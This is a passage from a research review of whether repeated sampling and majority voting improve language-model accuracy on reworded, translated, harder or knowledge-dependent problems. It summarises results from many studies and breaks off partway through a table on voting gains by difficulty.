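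A gain close to zero is ambiguous in the same way. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of how models read legal documents, voting over three identical calls changed the accuracy of four models by between −0.40 and +0.41 points on 30 test items. Voting may have corrected some answers and spoiled about as many others, as in case B, or the answers may hardly have varied, as in case C. The difference matters when an exact checker is available, because more samples would eventually solve every problem in case B but no additional ones in case C.

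### Variance and bias

Statisticians describe a similar difference by splitting error into variance and bias. If a kitchen scale's readings jump around, averaging E independent readings divides the variance by E. If the scale always shows 50 grams too much, the average will also be 50 grams too high.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) apply this split between bias and variance to repeated answers from a fixed language model in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They had OpenAI's o4-mini answer each GPQA question 320 times, giving a probability for every option, and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32 responses. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and the bias did not change.

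A vote returns one answer instead of an average, so it needs slightly different definitions. Let p_c be the probability of the correct answer and p_m that of the most common answer. Variance can then be the chance that a sample differs from the most common answer, and bias the lead of the most common answer over the correct one:

1 − p_c = (1 − p_m) + (p_m − p_c)

The left side is the error rate, and the terms on the right are variance and bias. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that Hägele and colleagues' measure is approximately proportional to these quantities when each sample is a single letter. In case A, all 50 points of error are variance. In case B, 10 points are variance and 40 are bias. In case C, all 50 are bias if the model repeats the same wrong answer on each problem it cannot solve.

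However, reducing variance by voting does not always raise accuracy. Suppose that in case C the model spreads its answers to each unsolvable problem evenly over ten wrong ones. Variance then makes up 45 of the 50 points of error, but voting still does not raise accuracy. On the harder half of case B, variance even helps, because the model is right only when it departs from its most common answer.

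*A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) uses the variance effect, which suits votes better. This is the error rate of a single prediction minus the error rate of the central prediction, which for a vote is the most common answer. It therefore equals the gain from unlimited voting, which is 50 points in case A and zero in case C. In case B, it is 10 points on the easier problems and −10 on the harder ones.

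Hägele and colleagues' main measure, variance as a share of total error, is a poor guide to the size of the gain. Graham and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the right option in eight of nine samples on every question. It scores 1, the maximum, because all its errors are variance. A model that picks the same wrong option in eight of nine samples scores 0.125. Case A also scores about 1, but unlimited voting would gain 50 points in that case, compared with 11 for the model that is right in eight of nine samples.

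### How do samples compare with separately trained networks?

Before the current language models existed, researchers studied averaging under shift mainly by training several image classifiers, called an ensemble, and combining their predictions. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained ten networks from different random starting values and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. Of the methods they compared, ensembles were the most accurate on the distorted images, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

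They also tested dropout, which makes repeated predictions with one network while randomly switching off parts of it. Of their methods, it is one of the closer analogues to sampling one language model repeatedly. They scored the predictions with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, for which lower is better. On distorted images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the median score was 0.425 for a single network, 0.349 with dropout and 0.299 for the ensemble. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the corresponding scores were 0.733, 0.754 and 0.667. Dropout achieved more than half of the ensemble's improvement on CIFAR-10 but did slightly worse than the single network on ImageNet.

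The ensemble's absolute advantage grew as the distortions became more damaging. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the Brier score by 0.08 at the lower quartile of the results, 0.13 at the median and 0.18 at the upper quartile. However, the improvement shrank from 32% to 23% of the single network's error. The same pattern appeared in case A, where the shift increased the percentage-point gain from five votes but reduced the share of errors removed.

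Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, explain why the gain can grow under shift. When an ensemble averages probabilities, the improvement in the Brier score exactly equals the variance among its members' predictions, and the members usually disagree more on shifted images. But this did not make ensembles unusually robust. When Abe and colleagues plotted accuracy on familiar images against accuracy on shifted ones, the ensembles fell on the same line as single networks, so an ensemble did about as well under shift as expected for a single network with the same accuracy on familiar images. This was also true of ensembles that combined networks with different designs.

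Samples from one language model probably share more errors than the members of an ensemble do. Each network in an ensemble starts from different random values and sees the training data in a different order, so some of its mistakes are its own, and averaging can reduce them. Repeated samples all come from the same trained model and the same prompt. If training left that model with a faulty method, the fault affects the distribution that every sample is drawn from, even if a second training run would have avoided it. Drawing the samples independently doesn't remove this fault, which counts as bias for repeated sampling but as variance for an ensemble. Results from ensembles may therefore overstate what repeated sampling can do under shift.

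Small random changes to a trained model do not seem to substitute for separate training. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested a method that makes 5,000 slightly altered copies of a model, keeps the 50 that do best on 200 example problems and takes a vote among them. With OLMo-3-7B, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.3% to 80.7%, while an ordinary vote among samples from the unaltered model reached 77.7%. On a set of olympiad problems, the ordinary vote scored slightly higher, 49.8% against 48.3%. The altered copies had their largest lead, about six points, in classifying chemical reactions.

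Even models from separate training runs can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among all 15 was right on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

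### What would a study need to record?

To tell the three effects apart, a study needs to record how many times the model gave each answer to each problem, before and after the shift. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, then with enough samples the vote will fail if one wrong answer takes the other 90%, and succeed if 30 wrong answers have 3% each. These two cases look the same if the study records only whether each sample was right.

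Ideally, the two sets of counts come from two versions of the same problem, such as an original and its translation, with the same model and temperature. If the problems differ, a change in the counts could come from the choice of problems rather than from the shift. The study also needs enough samples to distinguish rare answers from impossible ones. If the correct answer never appears in 16 samples, its probability could still be as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level. If it never appears in 300, the limit is about 1%.

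Researchers also need to count unreadable answers separately. In Althoubi's data, one model seemed to give 20 different answers on a test with four options, until the analysis left out responses that matched none of them. A shift in language or format could produce more such responses and make errors look scattered when the program has failed to read the answers correctly.

Althoubi's released records include the graded answer for each of 74,944 samples, so others can recalculate how the errors are distributed. The records cover eight samples per problem on five separate benchmarks. This is enough to compare the benchmarks, but the records do not include the same problem before and after a shift.

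## Does sampling help when the wording or language changes?

Repeated sampling helps with reworded and translated problems, but there is little sign that it helps more with these than with the originals, so most of the gap between them remains. Random changes of wording act much like noise, while rewrites found by deliberate search produce mistakes that recur about half the time. On code, extra tries raised scores on original and altered prompts by about the same proportion. On translated mathematics, gains in other languages were similar to those in English on an easier test and too noisy to compare on a harder one. The code and translation studies test the question directly because they vary both the shift and the number of samples. The other studies of wording only support inferences about voting.

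### Did the wording cause the failure?

A model that has solved a problem may fail on a reworded version because of the new wording, or because it doesn't solve the problem every time it is asked. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, tried to separate these two causes. Their method, MASTER, starts with a problem that a model has solved. A second language model rewrites the problem without changing its meaning, the first model answers the new version, and a verifier checks whether the meaning is unchanged and the answer is now wrong. If not, the rewriter gets feedback and tries again. Five searches run in parallel with up to three rewrites each, so the model has up to 15 chances to fail, and a single failure counts.

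A model that solves a problem 90% of the time has a 79% chance of failing at least once in 15 tries, even if rewriting the problem makes no difference. A majority vote would almost always solve such a problem, so a high failure rate in this test doesn't mean that voting would fail. As a control, Hou and colleagues asked two models the original questions as many times as MASTER had used the rewritten ones. They also gave the models each failing rewrite five more times.

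| Model and test | Failed at least once, original wording | Failed at least once, rewritten | Accuracy on failing rewrites when retested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 68% | 94% | 47% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 78% | 89% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 39% | 62% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH-500 | 42% | 63% | 46% |

Repeating the original question produced 64% to 88% as many failures as rewriting it. Rewriting added 11 to 26 percentage points. The comparison is rough because the rewritten questions were run at temperature zero and the repeats at 0.6.

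Hou and colleagues conclude from the retest that the weaknesses are reproducible. But the same figures show that the models could still solve many of the rewrites they had failed before. Because the figures are averages, they don't show whether a vote would recover the correct answers. It would if the models solved each rewrite about half the time and their errors were scattered, but not if they always solved half of the rewrites and never the others.

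One of the examples shows how a rewrite might make a wrong answer common. In the original problem, a man buys 16 glasses. They cost $5 each, but every second glass is sold at 60% of that price, so he pays $64. The rewrite adds a $10 vase and asks for the cost of the glasses alone. Llama-3-8B calculated $64 but then added the vase and answered $74. Three other models also got it wrong, answering about $12.50, $56 and $80. If Llama-3-8B usually adds the vase, a vote among its samples would also return $74, but we can't tell from one response whether it does.

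### Are searched-for rewrites different from random ones?

In ordinary use, wording varies without anyone trying to make the model fail. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, under 24 conditions. These included paraphrased questions, different worked examples, changes of temperature and tabs in place of spaces. No type of change was much more harmful than the others, and the researchers conclude that such changes act as arbitrary noise. Models answered more consistently on tasks they were better at, and accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in consistency.

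Voting would not necessarily remove this kind of noise. On one of the datasets, IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and gave the same answer under all 24 conditions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If errors had occurred at random, independently under each condition, the answers would have all matched for only 33% to 54% of the reviews. The errors therefore seem to cluster on certain reviews, and a vote can't correct the answer on a review that the model usually gets wrong.

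Even a large effect of wording may disappear when compared with the right baseline. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, which changed 14.9% of the answers. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%, so there was no clear evidence that gender itself mattered. When they applied the same check to an earlier study of medical prompts, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. But when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, changing the gender did shift the guesses in a consistent direction. Extra samples would make a bias like that more stable.

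The rewrites that MASTER finds by searching contain many of the same edits as random ones, such as extra details and reordered sentences. The main difference is that MASTER keeps the wording that the model answered incorrectly, while a set of random rewrites shows how the model does on average. Llama-3-8B's failure rate on GSM8K rose from 64% to 88% when Hou and colleagues ran ten searches of up to five rewrites each, instead of five searches of up to three.

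Some failures that a search selects are bad luck, which a vote can correct, and others come from real weaknesses. Many of those weaknesses seem to be specific to one model. Only 18% of the rewrites that defeated Llama-3.2-1B also defeated the DeepSeek model. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that random changes act as noise, but they left strong adversarial rewrites out of their study, so their finding does not contradict this.

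When a model answers the same prompt repeatedly, any effect of the wording applies to every sample. Suppose a yes-or-no question has many possible wordings, and a model is right 80% of the time on two thirds of them and 20% of the time on the rest. Its single-sample accuracy is 60%. A majority vote over many samples of one randomly chosen wording raises this only to about 67%, because the majority is wrong for a third of the wordings. If the samples are spread over all the wordings, the vote's accuracy approaches 100%. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) provides some evidence that this works in practice, citing earlier research in which a vote across prompt variations gave the highest overall accuracy on 11 classification tasks.

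### More tries on altered code prompts

The most direct test of wording is an old one. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, altered programming prompts in more than 30 ways, for example by adding typing errors to the task description, renaming functions or inserting blank lines. The changes were random, and human reviewers judged that about 90% of the altered prompts kept their original meaning. Automatic tests decided whether each program worked. The loss from altering the prompts was

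(coverage on original prompts − coverage on altered prompts) / coverage on original prompts

With a pool of 100 samples per prompt from CodeGen-16B, coverage rose on both sets of prompts as the number of tries grew, but this relative loss stayed about the same. For example, if the loss is 30%, a model that solves 30% of the original tasks in one try solves 21% of the altered ones. If more tries raise coverage on the original tasks to 60%, coverage on the altered tasks rises to 42%, and the gap doubles from 9 to 18 percentage points.

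The stable relative loss suggests that the model could not solve some of the altered tasks at all, or that its success rates on them were too low for 100 tries to make up the difference. If the alterations had only halved the success rate on every task, twice as many tries would have roughly made up for them, and the relative loss would have faded as coverage approached 100%. With a single greedy answer per task, CodeGen-16B solved only 30.5% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. Current models are far stronger, so the pattern may not hold for them.

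### Which problems break?

If people knew in advance which problems were fragile, they could use their extra samples on those. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in a competition to predict this. The organisers took problems that a model always solved and measured its accuracy on several types of rewrite. They called a problem fragile if at least one type lowered accuracy by 25 percentage points or more, and robust if none lowered it by more than 10. A problem can therefore count as fragile even if the model still solves every version at least 75% of the time. At 75%, a majority vote over five samples would be right about 90% of the time.

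When the organisers' data had labels for several models on the same problem, the labels always matched, so fragility seems to depend on the problem. Ishraq and colleagues used a model's internal state to estimate how long a problem would take to reason through, and predicted that problems needing long reasoning would be fragile. They were right in 28 of 34 cases, compared with 24 for a rule based on the length of the problem's text and 18 for one fixed prediction per model. But the relation reversed on a set of problems from MATH, where easier problems tended to be more fragile, probably because the organisers had applied one damaging type of rewrite to them more often.

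Rewording alone rarely made a competition problem fragile. The most common cause was an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, so the correct response was that no solution exists, though this estimate rests on only seven problems. The models often missed the contradiction. In a separate test, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B gave 274 responses to contradictory problems and never pointed out the contradiction. In 44% of them, it returned the answer to the original problem. After 274 failures, the average success rate is probably no higher than about 1%. At that rate, voting would almost never succeed, and even an exact checker would need hundreds of samples to find a correct response.

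### Choosing the best of eight in 55 languages

Translating a math problem changes its wording but not the mathematics. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning*, used GPT-4o to translate the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME and about 100 from MATH-500, so that each test was available in 55 languages, including English. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Math, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, answered each problem once with greedy decoding. The models also drew 2, 4 or 8 samples per problem, and a reward model with 72 billion parameters chose one of them.

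| Model and test | English, one greedy answer | English, best of 8 | Average of all 55 languages, one greedy answer | Average of all 55 languages, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, MATH | 67.7% | 76.8% | 46.0% | 56.3% |
| 7B, MATH | 83.8% | 86.9% | 69.3% | 74.6% |
| 1.5B, AIME | 20.0% | 36.7% | 16.4% | 20.1% |
| 7B, AIME | 20.0% | 26.7% | 20.1% | 25.8% |

On the MATH problems, sampling raised the average score across all languages by 10.2 points for the small model and 5.3 for the larger one, slightly more than the English gains of 9.1 and 3.0. The gap between English and the average barely narrowed, from 21.7 to 20.5 points for the small model and from 14.5 to 12.3 for the larger one. Sampling still removed a larger share of errors in English than in the all-language average, 28% against 19% for the small model and 19% against 17% for the larger one. The small model's gain ranged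 from one point in Persian to 18 in Italian and Thai.

Son and colleagues warn, mainly on the basis of AIME results, that sampling works less well outside English. In English, the small model's accuracy rose from 16.7% with two samples to 26.7% with four and 36.7% with eight. They report that in the other languages, the gains from different numbers of samples were largely indistinguishable and sometimes negative. The average over all languages rose with each increase in samples, but only to 20.1%.

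This contrast is fragile because each language has only 30 problems. The English improvement from two samples to eight is six more correct answers, and the two-sample score was below that of a single greedy answer. Comparing one greedy answer with the best of eight, the small model improved in 35 languages, got worse in nine and stayed the same in eleven. Slovenian and Vietnamese each gained 20 points, more than English. For the larger model, the paper's tables show similar gains in English (6.7 points) and on average (5.6). The main text conflicts with these tables, reporting that the larger model's English score rose from 20.0% with two samples to 36.7% with eight.

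Son and colleagues also report a gain of 20 points on the English AIME, compared with an average gain of 1.94 points across languages. Both figures come from a method that makes a model write one longer answer, so they don't measure the effect of repeated sampling.

Where translation did reduce the gain, the experiment can't show why, because the new language could have affected both the answering model and the reward model. Son and colleagues suggest that the answering model produced too few good candidates, but the reward model may also have failed to recognise correct ones. Measuring coverage would help to separate the two explanations. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) found that best-of-N could make translations worse for languages with little training data, because the models that scored them were unreliable. For languages with plenty of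 data, translations kept improving as N grew.

### Plain voting in different languages

Voting doesn't need a scorer, so it gives a cleaner test of the answering model. *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026) tested voting among eight samples on multiple-choice exam questions with images. Accuracy rose most in Bulgarian, Croatian, Hungarian and Serbian, where the model was moderately accurate. In Chinese, voting lowered one model's accuracy by 2.8 points.

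The paper's explanation is that the samples shared their mistakes. All eight agreed on 22.3% of the Chinese questions, compared with 15% or fewer in every other language. But when all eight agree, the vote returns the same answer as any one of them, so any loss relative to a single sample must come from questions on which they disagreed. The unanimous answers at most suggest that the samples also tended to share mistakes on the other Chinese questions.

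Some differences between languages came from a limit on how much text a model could write. For over a third of the English questions, the researchers' program could not extract an answer from any of one model's eight responses. Doubling the limit raised accuracy by 17.3 points in English and 8.5 in Chinese, but by only one or two points in most other languages. Researchers who ignored such failures could easily mistake the effect of a length limit for an effect of language.

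*Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (October 2026) is a research plan for a better-controlled comparison. The experiment will randomly assign problems in different languages to either one long attempt or several short ones, with the same limit on total text.

### Voting across languages

Another option is to ask the same question in several languages and take a vote. *x1* (2026) did this with ten versions of each mathematics problem, and the vote was far more accurate than the models had originally been. But this doesn't show that voting across languages works better than repeated sampling in one language. When a problem is in a language the model handles badly, most of the votes come from languages it handles better, so ten samples in its best language might do just as well.

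*When Languages Disagree* (2026) compares asking multiple-choice questions in several languages with sampling repeatedly in one. However many languages it used, the share of questions answered correctly in at least one language was higher than the accuracy of voting across languages or of repeated sampling in one language. But that share is a form of coverage, so it can't be lower than the accuracy of a vote among the same answers, and lucky guesses raise it quickly when there are few options. The fair comparison is with the coverage of an equal number of samples in one language.

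Agreement across languages can also serve as a training signal. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2026), in *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models*, had models translate English questions into other languages, answer every version and learn to favour the answers that were common across all of them. They never gave the models the correct answers. The average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on translated grade-school problems rose from 44.2% to 59.3%, which suggests the pooled answers were often right. But the method works poorly in languages the model barely understands. In Swahili, accuracy fell from 19.8% to 17.6%.

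## Does sampling help on harder, longer or unfamiliar problems?

Repeated sampling helps most on problems that a model already solves some of the time. It adds little when the model almost never reaches the right answer or lacks a fact the question depends on. The gain therefore tends to peak at medium difficulty. Experiments on longer word puzzles, more complex mathematics and a small geometry network test this fairly directly, because they vary the difficulty and use more than one sample. For new combinations of skills, new rules and missing facts, the comparison with familiar problems is mostly inferred.

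### Four letters instead of two

Wang and colleagues ran an early direct test with a letter-joining task, in which the prompt's examples had two words and the questions had four. They also asked the model whether a coin was still heads up after four flips, with examples that had two. The table compares one greedy answer with a vote among 40 samples.

| Model (parameters) | Letters, greedy | Letters, vote | Coin, greedy | Coin, vote |
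|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.4% | 50.5% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| GPT-3, earlier version (175 billion) | 7.8% | 10.0% | 71.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3, later version (175 billion) | 70.4% | 73.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 65.8% | 70.8% | 88.2% | 91.2% |

Voting didn't help UL2, which never joined four letters correctly and did no better than guessing on the coin task. Models that got a fair share of the letter problems right gained 3 to 5 points from voting. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the two versions of GPT-3 are the same size.

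Wang and colleagues note that PaLM and GPT-3 could already answer the two-letter and two-flip questions perfectly, so voting could not improve their scores. With four letters or flips, voting raised accuracy by as much as five points, which is small for a model that still made so many errors. PaLM's greedy accuracy on the four-letter questions lies between its greedy scores on GSM8K and SVAMP, but voting helped more on both of those sets. It raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, with worked examples in the prompt, and on SVAMP by 7.6 points. PaLM probably repeated the same mistakes on the longer lists of words, though the published figures don't include the wrong answers.

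### Longer tasks

Small error rates add up over long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. If its mistakes are random, voting at every step should almost eliminate them. With five votes on a step that has two possible results, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 steps, so the model completes all 100 steps correctly 99.9% of the time.

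*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related experiment in which Gemma 3 12B carried out a task over many turns without writing out its reasoning. At each turn, the researchers drew several samples and took a vote, using about as many tokens in total as one answer with reasoning would need. Voting improved accuracy only slightly. Using a larger model without reasoning worked better, and letting the original model reason worked far better. Voting should have removed most independent mistakes, so the model was probably making the same mistakes in many samples.

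*ParaThinker* (2025) reports that, for the same total number of tokens, voting over separate chains of reasoning was more accurate than one long chain. The largest vote combined 64 chains of up to 32,000 tokens each. This is compatible with the apparently opposite result above, because each sample in *ParaThinker* already contained long reasoning, and making a single chain longer had stopped helping. In the earlier experiment, none of the samples contained the reasoning that the model seems to have needed.

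Longer reasoning may now compare better with voting than these 2025 comparisons suggest. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that early reasoning models improved with longer reasoning only up to the longest length used in their training. AI companies seem to have begun to overcome that limit only within the past year, and perhaps only in some subjects. Voting is applied outside the model, so the model doesn't need to have learned to use the extra computation.

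### Continue or start again?

A small graph network, which is not a language model, allows a more controlled comparison between working for longer and starting again. In *Geometric Reasoning in the Embedding Space*, Mojžíšek, Hůla and colleagues (2025) trained the network to locate hidden points on a 20-by-20 grid from clues such as "these four points form a square" or "this point lies halfway between those two". The network starts with random values for the hidden points and refines them by repeating the same update. Running more updates is like reasoning for longer, and restarting from new random values is like drawing another sample.

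The training problems had four clues on average and the test problems had 14. The longest chain of deductions, in which each clue depends on the one before, averaged about three steps in the training problems and seven in the test problems. On problems like those in training, the network located every point correctly about 99% of the time. The table shows how often it did so on the 30,000 harder problems.

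| Updates | One start | Ten starts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 76.7% | 80.9% |
| 23 | 93.6% | 95.4% |

Eight more updates removed 73% of the errors, whereas ten starts removed 18%, despite taking ten times as much computation as one start. This is probably because a network that runs out of updates before finishing a long chain of deductions will do so wherever it starts. With 15 updates, the network correctly placed over 90% of the points that needed two or three deductions, but fewer than 20% of those that needed ten or more.

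Accuracy peaked at around 23 to 25 updates and then fell, because the network began to spoil solutions it had already found. Ten starts still helped a little at every number of updates. Mojžíšek and colleagues don't explain how they combined the ten results, so a majority vote might not give the same improvement.

### More complex mathematics

The most direct test of difficulty for language models is *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which uses programs to generate mathematics problems of increasing complexity from 40 templates. One template asks for the number of ways to distribute a set of letters among identical containers, and adding letters makes the problem harder. Sun, Hu and colleagues measured the coverage of leading reasoning models at six levels of complexity, allowing 1 to 32 attempts per problem.

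At the easier levels, coverage approached 100% as the number of attempts grew. Extra attempts helped less as the problems became more complex, and coverage was zero at level six. The models had enough room to write out a solution, since a standard method for one of the level-six problems requires tracking only 36 intermediate results.

A model that fails all 32 attempts at one problem could still have a success rate of up to 9% on it. But when a model solves none of the problems at a given level of complexity, its average success rate there must be much lower. Sun and colleagues suspect that more attempts wouldn't help, but this is a guess, since Brown and colleagues saw some problems solved for the first time only after hundreds or thousands of samples. The models Sun and colleagues tested date from early 2025, and stronger ones would probably fall to zero at a higher level of complexity,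 if at all.

Sampling may stop working because models calculate less and guess more as problems become more complex. When DeepSeek-R1 gave wrong answers about the rank of a matrix, calculation made up about 65% of its written reasoning at the lowest level of complexity and less than 40% at level seven. Guesses about the answer filled much of the difference. The calculations it did write were more reliable at the higher levels, so accumulated arithmetic errors don't fully explain the wrong answers. If a model tends to stop calculating when a problem looks long, many of its samples will fail for the same reason.

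Other failures look easier to fix with repeated sampling. On the simplest problems, about 38% of wrong responses had reached the correct answer and then changed it. Another sample might well stop at the correct answer, which would give a vote correct answers to count.

### New combinations of known skills

Sun and colleagues also tested whether a model could combine skills it had practised separately. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 problems at a time. In one case, the training problems asked for the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers or the roots of a polynomial. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. Training greatly improved the separate skills, but this rarely carried over to problems that needed both.

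Problems that required a new strategy were harder still. For example, a model trained to count words by listing cases might have to count the words of length n made from three letters, each used at most n − 1 times. The quick method is to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter. Accuracy on such problems stayed near zero in most settings, even after training.

These experiments measured accuracy without varying the number of samples, so they don't show whether more attempts would have produced the correct answer. For example, accuracy on one set of harder common-factor problems stayed at 3% after training on easier ones. With 32 samples per problem, coverage would be 62% if the model had a 3% chance on every problem, but still 3% if it always solved the same 3% of problems and never solved the rest.

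### New rules

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles meant to test adaptation to new rules. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on 100 non-public puzzles with 6 samples per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024. On 400 public puzzles, the score rose from 82.8% to 91.5%. The extra samples removed about half of the errors on each set, but raised the cost on the non-public set from $26 to $4,560 per puzzle.

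The extra accuracy did not come from longer reasoning. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample on the non-public puzzles, and on the public ones the larger run's samples were about half as long as the smaller run's.

This is evidence that sampling can help with unfamiliar rules, but it doesn't show how much a vote would add. The comparison started from six samples rather than one, and ARC Prize could only speculate about how the system searched for and chose an answer. OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, so the format was familiar even though the rules were new. With 1,024 samples, the system's final answers were still wrong on about 9% of the public puzzles, though the correct grid may have been among the samples for some of them.

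The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored only 41% to 53% on the non-public puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). This was a different model, with less computation and no direct training on the puzzles, so the drop can't be attributed to fewer samples. The same model scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor. Newer models have since largely solved ARC-AGI-2 too, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). These later scores compare different models, so they don't extend the 2024 comparison between 6 and 1,024 samples.

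### Facts the model lacks

Reasoning can sometimes replace a forgotten formula, but it can't recover an obscure person's birthday if nothing in the model points to the date. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, turn this into a mathematical limit. Suppose that a question has m equally likely answers and that the trained model contains I bits of information about the right one. However many samples one draws, and however one combines them, the chance of a wrong final answer is at least

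1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

A birthday has 365 possible values, so m is 365. If the model has no information about the date, the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%, and guessing is actually wrong 99.7% of the time. The limit applies to both voting and longer reasoning, because they use only information already in the model. It doesn't apply when a search engine or an exact checker adds outside information. With a checker, the model could try all 365 dates.

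In practice, it is hard to tell a missing fact from one that the model has stored but rarely produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, drew 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions asked for people's spouses, the authors of books, the record labels of musicians and the makers of products. These are the averages for the three models:

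| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random choice among the samples | 13.3% |
| One greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.3% |

Voting scored 8.7 points higher than a random sample but only 0.8 points higher than a single greedy answer, which takes about a thousandth of the compute. On 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong, so even an exact checker could not have found a correct one.

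One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. A majority vote over many samples would return "BMW", a case of false consensus. But at least one of 250 samples would probably be "Volvo", and an exact checker would identify it as correct.

A model can encode a fact and still fail to produce it in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues trained a simple classifier to judge answers from a model's internal activity. On 9% of the questions, the classifier rated the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced the correct answer.

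Reasoning before answering can help a model recall facts it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning improved Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20.1 points and of popular ones by 11.3, counting only facts the model had stored. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compared the coverage of the same models with reasoning on and off, and also argues that reasoning gives models access to stored knowledge. But *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that telling one reasoning model to think step by step added only about one point on two sets of factual questions.

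Zhao and colleagues found that switching reasoning on raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 20.1% to 41.4%. But making the reasoning longer did not consistently raise accuracy for most of the 14 models they tested, and often produced more wrong answers. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by over 15 percentage points when its reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300.

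They also tested voting, with 1, 5, 10 and 15 samples from each of five models. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose by about 4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about one point for GPT-5 mini, and didn't change for o3-mini. However, voting reduced wrong answers for every model, mainly because the models declined to answer more often. When voting removed a wrong answer that GPT-5 mini had given on SimpleQA with a single sample, it replaced it with a refusal 74% of the time and with the correct answer 26% of the time. A plausible explanation is that wrong names and dates differ between samples, while "I don't know" is the same each time and can therefore win the vote.

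On 200 questions about obscure facts, more computation helped GPT-5 mini only when it could search a collection of documents. With search, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0%. Without search, its accuracy did not improve even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens. This experiment varied the amount of reasoning and searching within one attempt, so it doesn't show how much several attempts with search would help.

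### Do gains shrink steadily as problems get harder?

Repeated sampling can't help on problems that the model always solves or never solves, so the gain must peak somewhere in between. Where it peaks depends on the number of samples and how the final answer is chosen from them.

For coverage with k samples, the gain on a single problem is largest when the success rate is

1 − k^(−1/(k − 1))

With an exact checker, drawing 8 samples adds the most on problems where a single sample is right about 26% of the time. That rate falls to about 11% for 32 samples and 0.7% for 1,000, so drawing more samples moves the largest gain towards harder problems. Voting needs a higher success rate. On a question with two possible answers, five votes add the most when the model is right about 76% of the time, and this rate moves towards 50% with more votes. It can be lower on questions with many possible answers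 if the model's errors are spread across them.

Wang and colleagues' arithmetic results follow this pattern. They tested the five models in the earlier table on six sets of problems, which gives 30 comparisons between one greedy answer and a vote of 40. Grouping these by greedy accuracy gives the following averages:

| Greedy accuracy | Comparisons | Average gain from voting |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 10 | 6.4 points |
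| 35% to 61% | 12 | 14.7 points |
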